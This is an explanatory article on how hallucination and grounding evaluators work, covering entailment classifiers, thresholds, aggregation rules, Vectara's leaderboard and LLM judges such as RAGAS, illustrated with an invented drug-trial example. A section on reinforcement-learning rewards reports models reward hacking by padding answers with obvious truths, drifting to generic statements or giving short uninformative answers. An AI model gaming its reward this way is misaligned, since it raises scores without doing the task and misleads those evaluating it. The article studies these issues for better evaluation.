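# How evaluators judge whether language model outputs are grounded in their sources, and what evidence they discard

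## What does it mean for an output to be grounded in its source?

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word, using patterns from very large collections of writing. The text is often supposed to be based on a particular document. For example, a model may summarise a medical report, answer a question from a company's manuals, or write the paragraph above web search results. In a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant passages and places them in the model's prompt, so that the model can answer from them instead of relying only on what training has stored in its parameters.

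Retrieval reduces errors, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from the company Vectara, reports that models still add unsupported or contradictory material even when the passages in the prompt are relevant. Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of many search pages, indicate the scale. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 Overviews over 40 days in spring 2026 and split those they could check into 98,020 separate claims, 11.0% of which were not supported by the cited pages. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and estimated that a cited page supported only 56.7% of the cited statements, with a confidence interval of about 45% to 69%.

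The two results are far apart. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and their different checking program. The two teams also counted different pages as the source. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the Overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to the statement. A statement with the wrong citation could therefore pass in Xu and colleagues' audit and fail in the other.

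Readers may miss such errors because, as Agnoli and colleagues note, people rarely check an Overview against its sources. Even direct knowledge of the original may not protect them. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an AI-generated summary of it. Those who read a misleading summary were significantly less likely to remember the event correctly than those who read an accurate one.

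Developers therefore often add an evaluator, a second program that takes the source and the answer and judges whether the answer is grounded in the source. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) surveys the main approaches. Some evaluators are small classifiers trained to decide whether the source implies the answer, while others are general language models prompted to judge another model's work. A third design also feeds the criticism back to a model, which rewrites the answer before release.

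### Sources, claims and how they relate

The source is the text or data that an answer is supposed to be based on, such as a document, a set of retrieved passages or the output of a software tool. The response is the model's answer. A claim is one checkable statement in the response. A sentence can contain several claims or, if it is just a greeting, none.

A source can support a claim by stating or implying it, contradict the claim, or do neither. In the last case, the claim is unsupported; *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, calls this relation "undetermined". "Hallucination" is a loose term that usually covers both contradicted and unsupported claims.

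*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of answers to questions about long documents, tested a judge prompt that contains a short example of these relations. The example's two-sentence source states that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradicted, and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported because the source contains no prices. The prompt has a separate label for sentences that need no evidence, such as "Enjoy your fruit!"

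The same relations are less obvious in real responses. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, one Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, while the cited pages described a flyby without an orbit. Another stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages mentioned. Contradictions like the first made up 2.7% of all claims, and absences like the second made up 7.0%. Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on social media or video platforms, so some claims counted as absent may have had support there.

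Xu and colleagues also needed labels for cases the three relations do not describe well. In 1.4% of claims, the cited pages disagreed with one another, for instance over whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024. In another 4.4%, the pages supported the claim only in less specific terms, and the team counted these claims as consistent with the source. Labeling claims only as supported or unsupported would lose both distinctions.

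### Grounded and factual

A claim is grounded if it follows from the source, and factual if it is true of the world. Writers also call grounded claims "faithful" or "supported", but distinguishing groundedness from factuality matters more than the choice of word.

Suppose a travel brochure contains the sentence "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." A summary that repeats the sentence is grounded but false. If the summary adds that much of the present wall dates from the Ming dynasty, and the brochure gives no dates, the addition is true but ungrounded. Kenthapadi and colleagues point out that a healthcare company may want its chatbot to answer only from a set of articles the company considers authoritative. A well-supported medical claim that disagrees with those articles would still count as ungrounded.

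Groundedness is a narrower property than truth, but it is easier to check. An evaluator can compare a response with a finite text, whereas checking its truth may require evidence from anywhere. A user who sees the relevant passage can also confirm the claim without trusting the model. Some benchmarks measure groundedness and factual accuracy separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, has one test for grounding and another for "parametric" factuality, meaning the accuracy of answers drawn from the model's parameters, although its headline figure averages these with two other tests.

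Agnoli and colleagues scored the same health Overviews both for grounding and against criteria written by physicians, and found essentially no relationship between the two scores (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). Overviews with no citations did about as well on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness as those with citations.

This finding needs some care because both measurements were automated, and the grounding classifier agreed with human coders on only 81 of 100 statements, which would tend to weaken any correlation. Short, single questions did show a weak positive relationship, of 0.06. More importantly, 89% of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for missing content rather than for errors in what they stated, and a grounding check examines only what a response contains.

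The same limit applies to grounding in general. Kohno also analysed AI summaries of videos and found that the majority left out the most central event. Every sentence in such a summary might still be grounded. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges" which affected its revenue. This answer follows from the financial report but is useless, so their benchmark separately checks whether the response addresses the request.

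### Attribution to identified sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) gives an influential account of when a statement follows from its sources, under the name "attributable to identified sources". A statement, s, is attributable to a set of identified passages, P, if a "generic hearer" would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The statement has to make sense on its own, so an assessor first fills in whatever the surrounding text supplies, such as who "she" is or which year "last year" was.

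Because the statement begins "According to P", the hearer judges only what P says, not whether P is correct. The brochure's sentence about the Great Wall therefore passes. The hearer is an imagined ordinary reader of the language, so support depends on how such a person would understand the passages. This standard is looser than formal proof and allows simple inferences that the passages do not state.

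This is a sensible standard for ordinary language, but it does not settle exactly how much background knowledge the hearer may use, and two human annotators standing in for the hearer may label the same claim differently. Jacovi and colleagues, who use Rashkin and colleagues' definition as their standard of full grounding, tried one judge prompt that forbids world knowledge unless it is "truly trivial".

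"Hallucination rate" and "faithfulness" also have meanings that do not involve comparing a response with a source. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, uses "hallucination rate" for how often a model guesses, instead of admitting ignorance, on questions it cannot answer correctly from memory. "Faithfulness" can also mean whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drove its answer, as in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026).

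### An example with two sources and five claims

An invented medical case shows how these definitions work together. Suppose that a user asks about drug X, and the system retrieves two documents.

Source A reports a trial of 240 adults. Stroke occurred in 6% of those who took drug X and 9% of those who did not. The report describes drug X as "associated with" fewer strokes and adds that the trial was too small to assess bleeding.

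Source B is a press release from the drug's maker. It contains the sentence "Drug X prevents strokes."

The model's response makes five claims:

| Claim in the response | Relevant content of the sources | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The trial had 240 adults. | A gives this number. | Explicit in A |
| 2. Drug X prevents strokes. | B uses these words; A has only "associated with". | Only in B, and stronger than A |
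| 3. The stroke rate was a third lower. | A gives rates of 6% and 9%. | Implied by arithmetic |
| 4. Stroke is a leading cause of disability. | Neither document mentions disability. | True but absent, so unsupported |
| 5. The trial showed no bleeding risk. | A describes the trial as too small to assess bleeding. | Contradicted by A |

Checking claim 3 requires a calculation. The two rates differ by 3 percentage points, and 3 divided by 9 is one third. Neither document contains the words "a third", so an evaluator that looks for matching wording could miss the support, but a generic hearer who does the calculation would accept the claim.

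Claim 2 is harder to judge. "Associated with" means only that people who took the drug had fewer strokes, while "prevents" means that the drug was the reason. If the source is A alone, the claim is unsupported. If the source includes B, the claim is stated explicitly, but only in a document from a company with an interest in selling the drug.

The status of claim 5 depends on its wording. The response attributes a finding about bleeding to the trial, and A contradicts this because the trial could not assess bleeding. If the response had said only that drug X carries no bleeding risk, the claim would be unsupported instead, because A does not establish whether the drug carries that risk.

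### From comparison to decision

Every evaluator has to choose a unit of the output to check, compare it with the source, and give a verdict. If there are several verdicts, it has to combine them, and the result has to lead to some action. Designers may build these stages as separate programs or have a single model perform them all at once.

An evaluator can judge the whole response, a sentence, a claim or a span (any marked stretch of text). The choice affects what a verdict can express. Suppose the model had put its first three claims into one sentence: "In a trial of 240 adults, drug X prevented strokes, lowering the rate by a third." A sentence-level evaluator would have to give one label to a number stated outright in A, a causal claim found only in B and a correct calculation. A claim-level evaluator can label each separately, but it first needs a reliable way to split the sentence,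 because any claim missed at that step is never compared with the source. When Xu and colleagues checked the program that extracted their claims, they found that 98% of the extracted claims were sound but that the program had missed about 17% of the facts in the sampled Overviews.

A classifier trained to recognise implication or a prompted language model may make the comparison. The result may be a probability, a label or a written explanation, which the evaluator turns into a verdict. The correct verdict depends on which documents the designer has already chosen to supply. In the drug example, leaving out the press release changes the correct verdict on claim 2, even though the response is the same.

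Aggregation is the rule for turning several verdicts into one. Suppose a grounded claim counts as 1 and any other claim as 0. If both documents are the source and B's sentence is accepted as sufficient support, the five verdicts are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.6. With A alone, claim 2 fails and the mean falls to 0.4. The minimum is 0 in both cases, because a single failed claim makes it 0. Jacovi and colleagues use this kind of strict rule, counting a response as accurate only if every claim that needs grounding has it. Under that rule, a response that failed only on the harmless sentence about disability would receive the same verdict as one that failed only on bleeding.

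Belikova and Rykov treat splitting, thresholding and aggregation as part of what a reported score measures, so two evaluators can report different scores even when they check individual claims against the source equally well. They also point out that detailed verdicts can usually be converted into a verdict on the whole response, but the reverse requires further analysis. For example, a user cannot tell from a score of 0.6 that claims 4 and 5 are the problem.

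The last stage is the action, in which a system might release the response, attach a warning, send it to a person, or have a model rewrite it. These actions require different amounts of information. Blocking a response requires only a yes or no, but an editor correcting claim 5 needs the claim and the sentence about bleeding in source A.

### Three meanings of provenance

Provenance is the general word for where a claim's support comes from, and in this setting it covers three separate questions. One is which passage supports the claim. For the number of adults, the answer is a line in the trial report. Another is what kind of evidence that passage contains. A measured result and a sentence of advertising can both support a claim, and the difference matters a great deal for claim 2. The remaining question is whether the model actually used the source when it wrote the claim, or drew on its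 own memory, meaning the information stored in its parameters. (Belikova and Rykov use "provenance" for something else, namely whether the errors in a test set arose naturally or researchers created them.)

The question about memory is the hardest to answer from the outside. Agnoli and colleagues consider several explanations for their finding that grounding and accuracy were unrelated. The online sources may be out of date. Google's model may rely more on its parameters than on the retrieved pages, or it may write an answer first and then look for matching citations. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data, and they suggest comparing the same model's answers with and without retrieval.

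In the drug example, claim 4 probably came from the model's memory, since neither document mentions disability. Claim 1 could have too. If the trial report was in the model's training data, the model might have produced the figure of 240 without using the retrieved copy. An evaluator that compares only the response with the source would return "supported" whether or not the model used that copy.

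## How does a binary classifier decide, and what does its threshold remove?

A binary classifier takes a source and a claim and returns one of two labels, usually "grounded" or "hallucinated". It first computes a number between 0 and 1, then compares that number with a cutoff, called the threshold, to choose the label. Most of these classifiers developed from research on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another.

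### From entailment to fact-checking

An entailment model compares a premise with a hypothesis. It returns "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. These labels correspond closely to supported, contradicted and unsupported, so entailment models were a natural tool for checking summaries. The article serves as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

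The main obstacle was the length of documents. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual entailment datasets are a poor fit for reasoning over a whole document. FactCC, an early classifier from 2020, predicted directly whether a summary was consistent with its article. SummaC (2022) scored pairs of sentences, one from the document and one from the summary, and aggregated the scores. TRUE, also from 2022, contributed an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters. AlignScore (2023) had only 355 million parameters, but it was trained on 4.7 million examples adapted from several language tasks, and it compared each claim with larger chunks of the document.

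In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argued that these classifiers still missed individual facts inside a sentence. In one example, a model summarises a broadcast discussion by writing that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the discussion accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one. The summary sentence contains four facts, and one of them is wrong. To catch the error, a classifier has to check all four and combine remarks from different parts of the discussion.

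### From two texts to one label

FactCG, the classifier that Lei and colleagues built at Microsoft, follows a typical procedure. It cuts the document at sentence boundaries into chunks of roughly 400 to 550 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word, and pairs each chunk with the claim. One version, built on the language model Flan-T5, computes a raw score, *a*, for the answer "Yes" and another, *b*, for the answer "No". A function called softmax converts these into a probability of support:

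p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, for example, p is 0.88. The program repeats this for every chunk, Dⱼ, and keeps the highest result as the score of the whole document for claim *c*:

M(doc, c) = maxⱼ p(Dⱼ, c)

Lei and colleagues then write the verdict, *y*, as

y = P(M(doc, c) ≥ θ | doc)

where θ is the threshold. The score for a given document and claim is a fixed number, so the outer P can only be 1 or 0. In practice, *y* is 1 (grounded) if the score reaches θ, and 0 (ungrounded) if it does not.

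MiniCheck works in nearly the same way, with a default threshold of 0.5. Both classifiers classify single sentences, so a developer who wants a verdict on a whole response has to add an aggregation rule, such as taking the lowest sentence score. Vectara's classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), can instead score an entire summary at once, but then the aggregation happens inside the model and no one can inspect the rule.

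### How MiniCheck's training data are made

Large collections of real, annotated errors are expensive to build, and most existing ones are test sets. Tang and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate training examples in two ways.

The first method starts from a human-written claim, which GPT-3.5 splits into small facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that imply the fact only together. GPT-4 then writes one document containing all the sentences, and this document and the claim form a grounded example. To make an ungrounded example, GPT-4 writes a new document with one sentence left out, then confirms that the fact this sentence helped imply no longer follows.

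In the drug example from the previous section, the fact might be that the stroke rate was a third lower. One sentence would give the 6% rate and the other the 9% rate. Without the second sentence, the document still discusses strokes and drug X and contains a relevant number, but it no longer supports the claim. A classifier that only matches words would probably get this pair wrong.

Tang and colleagues also merged different subsets of the facts into smaller claims. The same document might support one of these claims but not another, which pushes the classifier to check every fact.

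The second method starts from a human-written document, which makes the examples more realistic. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. The program then deletes the document's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion a model decides whether the facts in the summary still follow from the remaining text. The method also compares each summary sentence with the other two thirds of the document, which may support it indirectly.

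The two methods produced 14,000 examples. To train their best classifier, a 770-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset.

### Results on LLM-AggreFact

To test MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combined ten datasets of claims with human verdicts. The claims come from summaries, search engines' answers, Wikipedia and other settings. Because grounded claims usually outnumber ungrounded ones, the benchmark uses balanced accuracy:

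balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP is the number of grounded claims the classifier accepts, and FN is the number it wrongly rejects. TN is the number of ungrounded claims it rejects, and FP is the number it wrongly accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on grounded and ungrounded claims. If 90 of 100 claims are grounded, a classifier that accepts every claim has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

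A classifier with good balanced accuracy can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks 100 claims, 90 of them grounded. It accepts 81 of the grounded claims and rejects 6 of the 10 ungrounded ones. Its success rates are 90% and 60%, which average to a balanced accuracy of 75%. But 9 of the 15 claims it rejected were grounded.

The table gives average balanced accuracy from the original test and from a later one by Lei and colleagues, who added an eleventh dataset.

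| Evaluator | 2024 test, one fixed threshold | 2025 test, threshold tuned for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE's entailment classifier | 61.0% | not tested |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5 version) | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| OpenAI's model, prompted | 75.3% (GPT-4) | 75.9% (GPT-4o) |
| FactCG (best version) | not yet built | 77.2% |

In 2024, MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4, and checking the 13,000 test claims cost about $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. FactCG later had the highest average in either test, although both tests predate the language models of 2026. Averages also hide large differences between datasets. MiniCheck scored 85.2% on one set of long answers to questions but only 59.0% on answers to expert-written questions, where GPT-4 did no better.

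FactCG's improvement came mostly from harder training examples. Lei and colleagues estimated how many linked facts a classifier needs to verify a claim. One was enough in 71% of MiniCheck's second type of synthetic example, compared with 43% to 51% of real model outputs, depending on the task. They therefore used GPT-4o to map the relations between people, places and things in a document, and generated claims that depended on a chain of three or four relations. Removing one relation from the document turned a grounded example into an ungrounded one, so a language model didn't have to decide the label.

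Lei and colleagues also tested whether classifiers that correctly label a claim "grounded" rely on the evidence for it. They took Wikipedia claims that needed several sentences of evidence and deleted sentences from the source document until no complete set of evidence remained. A classifier that had relied on the evidence should then change its verdict. The best version of FactCG did so for only 45% of the claims it had correctly accepted, and MiniCheck, built on the same underlying model, did so for 38%.

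### The five claims under a threshold

Suppose a classifier of this kind checks the five claims about drug X against the trial report (source A) and the press release (source B), each of which fits in one chunk. The scores here are invented.

| Claim | Score with A | Score with B | Best score | Label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The trial had 240 adults. | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 | Grounded |
| 2. Drug X prevents strokes. | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.97 | Grounded |
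| 3. The stroke rate was a third lower. | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.58 | Grounded |
| 4. Stroke is a leading cause of disability. | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Ungrounded |
| 5. The trial showed no bleeding risk. | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Ungrounded |

Keeping only the best score discards the record of which chunk produced it. Claims 1 and 2 receive the same label and nearly the same score, although a trial report supports claim 1 and advertising supports claim 2. Claim 2's low score against the trial report is also discarded. In general, if one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it, the claim still passes because only the highest score counts.

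A developer can easily record which chunk scored highest, which would help with claim 2 but not with claim 5. For claim 5, the highest-scoring chunk is a press release that does not mention bleeding. The trial report scores lower for support because its sentence about bleeding contradicts the claim.

Taking the maximum also assumes that a single chunk contains all the evidence for a claim. Tang and colleagues state this assumption and found no need to relax it for their datasets. But if a long report gave the 6% rate in one chunk and the 9% rate in another, neither chunk alone would imply claim 3, and the classifier could reject a correct calculation.

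The label "ungrounded" also does not distinguish claim 4, which is unsupported, from claim 5, which is contradicted, because MiniCheck and FactCG merge the "contradiction" and "neutral" labels of their entailment data. Tang and colleagues justify the merger by noting that contradictions are rare in their benchmark. In Xu and colleagues' audit of Google's AI Overviews, however, contradictions made up about a quarter of the claims that the cited pages did not support.

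Combining the claim scores removes more information. Under the strict rule, the response's score is its lowest claim score, 0.04, so the response is labeled ungrounded. It would get the same label if the model corrected claim 4 and left only claim 5 false, or if the model added eight more false claims for a total of ten. The label also doesn't show where the errors are.

A mean would change with the number of errors, but the mean of the five scores is 0.52, which is above the threshold. The whole response would therefore pass despite its false statement about bleeding.

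The strict rule also penalizes longer responses. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being ungrounded, about 10% of responses with five claims and about 45% of responses with thirty will contain at least one ungrounded claim. A model that writes longer answers will therefore look less reliable even if each of its claims is just as likely to be grounded.

Splitting sentences into smaller claims helps locate errors, but it does not reliably make the verdicts more accurate. When Tang and colleagues tried it, GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points and their best classifier's fell by 1.4, while the cost increased two to four times. They advised against splitting unless it clearly improved accuracy, but acknowledged that without it their classifiers do not show which part of a sentence is wrong.

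### Why a probability of support is not a degree of support

Publishing the score instead of the label would give readers more information, but the score is easy to misread.

The training examples for MiniCheck and FactCG have only two labels, 1 for grounded and 0 for ungrounded. Training penalises the classifier for giving a low probability to the correct label, and the average penalty is smallest when the score equals the share of similar examples labelled 1. A score of 0.58 therefore means, at best, that about 58% of similar source-claim pairs are grounded. It does not mean that the source supports 58% of the claim, or that the evidence is moderately strong.

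Claim 3 is fully supported because the arithmetic is correct. Its score of 0.58 reflects the classifier's difficulty with the calculation. Claim 2 scores 0.97 because the press release contains the same words, but the score doesn't measure whether the press release is good evidence. Ranking by score would put Claim 2, an advertising slogan, well above Claim 3, a result calculated from trial data.

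Vectara says an HHEM score of 0 means the response is "not evidenced at all" by the source and a score of 1 means it is fully supported. This is reasonable for the two ends of the scale, but users may read 0.5 as "half supported". A score of 0.5 could come from a response that is half right, a vague sentence on which human annotators would disagree, or a plain statement in a type of document the classifier handles badly.

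A classifier's score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that claims scored 0.8 are grounded about 80% of the time. Tang and colleagues report that most classifiers return scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes in the threshold have little effect. But Lei and colleagues found that using one threshold for all datasets changed the results. They tuned the threshold separately for each dataset and left calibration for later work. A company without annotated examples could not do the same tuning, so it may get a lower score than FactCG's 77.2%.

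If the scores are well calibrated, the right threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is grounded, *L* the cost of releasing an ungrounded claim and *B* the cost of blocking a grounded one. Releasing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and blocking has an expected cost of p × B. Releasing is cheaper when

p > L / (L + B)

If releasing an ungrounded claim is as harmful as withholding a grounded one, the threshold is 0.5. If releasing it is nine times as harmful, as it might be in medicine, the threshold is 0.9, and claim 3 should go to a person for review. Someone who receives only the label "grounded" cannot make this adjustment, because scores of 0.58 and 0.98 both get that label at a threshold of 0.5.

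### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

The best-known use of a binary classifier is probably Vectara's public ranking of language models, which began in 2023. Each model summarises the same articles, and HHEM scores each summary. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries below that threshold.

A later version of the leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and reports separately how often each model answers, since a model could otherwise improve its rank by declining difficult articles. The instructions limit summaries to a fifth of the article's length, which reduces but does not remove the advantage of writing very little.

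In the rankings Vectara published with the new version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model that Google had just released, scored 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking mainly reflects one generation of models.

These rates count summaries that HHEM flagged, so they include its false alarms and leave out the errors it missed. Each flagged summary counts once, however many errors it contains, so a model that makes ten errors in one summary will rank above a model that makes one error in each of two summaries.

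Vectara's researchers have published evidence of the classifier's limits. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version, on whole summaries from four annotated datasets. Its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%, ranging from 76.6% on summaries by older models to 52.6% on FaithBench, a collection of summaries by newer ones. The FaithBench score is low partly because the collection's builders chose articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed. GPT-4o, the best prompted model, averaged 77.4%. The paper proposes a replacement called FaithJudge, which gives a language model human-annotated examples before it judges.

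The current leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, Vectara's commercial version of HHEM. According to Vectara, it has a more advanced base model than the open version and can handle much longer texts, so the open version's accuracy is only a rough guide to how reliable the rankings are.

### The case for a simple verdict

Binary classifiers remain popular partly because many systems have to decide within a fraction of a second whether to show an answer, and can use only a yes or a no. A small classifier with fixed parameters is also easy to rerun when someone disputes a result, and a company can keep using the same version, whereas the provider of a large language model may change or withdraw it.

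In *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, Yamada and Arase (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters on groups of three texts: a source, a grounded response and a hallucinated response. Training moved the model's internal representations of the source and the grounded response closer together and pushed the representation of the hallucinated response away. The classifier took 0.03 seconds per response, making it about 67 times faster than GPT-4o.

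The small classifier's overall accuracy was close to GPT-4o's, but the two made different mistakes. The small classifier caught 83% of the hallucinated responses, and about 60% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. GPT-4o caught only 57%, but 86% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. The small classifier was clearly better on descriptions of structured data and worse on news summaries. Both did worse when a response contained only a few errors, although the small classifier's lead over GPT-4o was largest on those responses.

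The classifier's speed matters less if a person must slowly review every response it flags. Since four in ten flags are false, a reviewer would spend a lot of time searching sound responses for errors that aren't there, and the label would not help narrow the search. Yamada and Arase leave locating hallucinated passages to future work.

### Binary rewards in training

There is also evidence that discarding detail can be useful. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used an evaluator's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model generates responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. They compared a yes/no reward with a continuous one on two versions of the Qwen3 language model.

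For the binary reward, a program searches a stored set of web pages for passages relevant to the response. A larger model then compares the whole response with these passages. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The continuous reward, VeriScore, extracts the individual claims, checks each one and returns the share that the passages support.

The binary reward is closer to a test of factual accuracy than of grounding, because the pages come from the web and the model being trained does not see them. It also accepts unsupported claims along with supported ones, whereas MiniCheck and FactCG group unsupported claims with contradicted ones.

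The results for the larger Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, favored the binary reward:

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (quality of open-ended answers, higher is better) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

Both rewards reduced errors, but only the continuous one badly damaged the quality of open-ended answers. In biographies written by the model trained with the binary reward, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model also learned to answer "I don't know", which earns a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing.

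Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted. If nine of ten claims in a response are supported, its VeriScore is 0.9. Adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 0.95, although the false claim remains and the answer is more tedious to read. The same padding does not raise the binary reward. Models trained with VeriScore drifted toward general statements and correct but irrelevant information.

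The binary reward does lose information, and the training algorithm shows exactly how. It generates a group of responses to each prompt and converts every reward, *r*, into an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If one response in a group of four is free of contradictions, it has an advantage of about 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each, whether each contains one error or ten. If all four contain an error, every reward is 0 and the group gives no basis for preferring one response over another. This loss of detail is tolerable in training, which averages over a very large number of responses, but a person checking a single answer has no such average to rely on.

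When Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward by thresholding it at 0.5, quality still fell, so a yes/no signal was not enough on its own to prevent gaming. They conclude that the benefit comes from judging the response as a whole and tolerating no contradictions.

The model could game their own reward too. Training also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When this penalty was weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which offer few opportunities for contradiction. Tripling the penalty's weight prevented this, so the good result also depends on a signal that does not measure grounding.

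## How does a language model judge turn a response into one score?

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to assess another model's response. Unlike a binary classifier, it needs no training on examples of hallucination, and it can return whatever the prompt specifies, such as a number, a label for each claim or a written explanation. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six groups of hallucination metrics on the output of 37 language models. The metrics often disagreed with human judgments, but GPT-4 as a judge did best overall.

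There are two main ways to get a single score from a judge. In direct scoring, the judge rates the response on a scale. In decomposition, it splits the response into claims and answers yes or no for each, and a program reports the fraction that got a yes.

### Rating the response directly

G-Eval, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2023, is probably the best-known direct method. The developer describes the task and the quality of interest, such as consistency with the source. The judge writes a list of evaluation steps, follows them, and rates the response, typically from 1 to 5. Language models tend to repeat the same few whole numbers, so G-Eval weights each possible rating, *s*, by the probability, p(s), that the model gives it:

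score = Σ p(s) × s

Averaging the possible ratings by their probability gives a score of 3 both when the judge puts all its probability on 3 and when it splits it evenly between 1 and 5 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3). Such a split might arise when the rating depends on whether one important sentence counts as implied by the source. A person would want to look at that response, but the score alone doesn't distinguish it from one the judge consistently rates as mediocre.

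TruLens, an open-source evaluation library, also uses ratings, but it collects one for each sentence and averages them. A sentence that the source partly supports can then receive partial credit, which a yes-or-no judgment does not allow.

In a direct rating, a point has no fixed value. A 6 out of 10 might mean that the source supports 60% of the claims, or that it supports all of them except one serious error. Es, James and colleagues (2023) note in *Ragas* that such ratings can work well but are sensitive to the design of the prompt.

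### Counting supported claims

RAGAS, the method that Es and colleagues proposed instead, gives the number a definite meaning. The judge receives the question and the response, and writes one or more short statements for each sentence of the response. A second prompt supplies the retrieved passages and the list of statements. For each statement, the judge writes a brief explanation and then answers yes or no to whether the passages support it. A program computes the score, which Es and colleagues call faithfulness:

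F = |V| / |S|

|S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that got a yes.

To test this, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which were too recent for ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction in the prompt and once without it. Human annotators then chose the more faithful of the two answers. RAGAS gave the higher score to the same answer in 95% of cases, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. Agreement fell to 54%, close to chance, when ChatGPT picked the better answer directly.

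This was a fairly easy test for a claim counter because one answer in each pair came from a model that had not seen the page. It also tested only the order of two scores, so it gives little evidence about whether a score of 0.6 is accurate. *ragR* (2026), a software package that reimplements the RAGAS measures in the R programming language, compared its judge with two human annotators on three document collections. The judge generally agreed with them, but less closely when it had to identify unsupported statements, which is the main purpose of the measure.

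Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed a similar measure, *FActScore*, for long texts. They had three language models write biographies of 183 people. They then split each biography into "atomic facts", which each convey one piece of information, and checked the facts against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it agrees to write. This tests factual accuracy more than grounding, but the same calculation works with any source.

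Their case for counting supported facts is strong. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. In one illustration, the strict rule gives two biographies a score of zero each, although Wikipedia supports 66.7% of the facts in one and 10.0% in the other.

However, each fact still gets only a yes or a no, so every "not supported" fact lowers the score by the same amount, whatever the reason for the label. Min and colleagues examined 30 such facts from PerplexityAI, a model connected to a search engine. Thirteen of them each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence. Another seven were mostly things that the relevant page would have mentioned if they were true, such as an actor's appearance in a film. Five were subjective statements, often ones the model had copied from Wikipedia itself, and three were annotators' mistakes.

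### Two responses that score 0.6

In the drug example, three of the five claims count as grounded when the source includes both the trial report and the press release, so the response scores 0.6. The claims about disability and bleeding fail.

A more lenient judge might also accept that stroke is a leading cause of disability, because this is common knowledge. The score would then be 4/5, or 0.8. The basic RAGAS prompt does not specify whether judges may rely on common knowledge, so two judges could follow it and differ by 0.2 on the same response.

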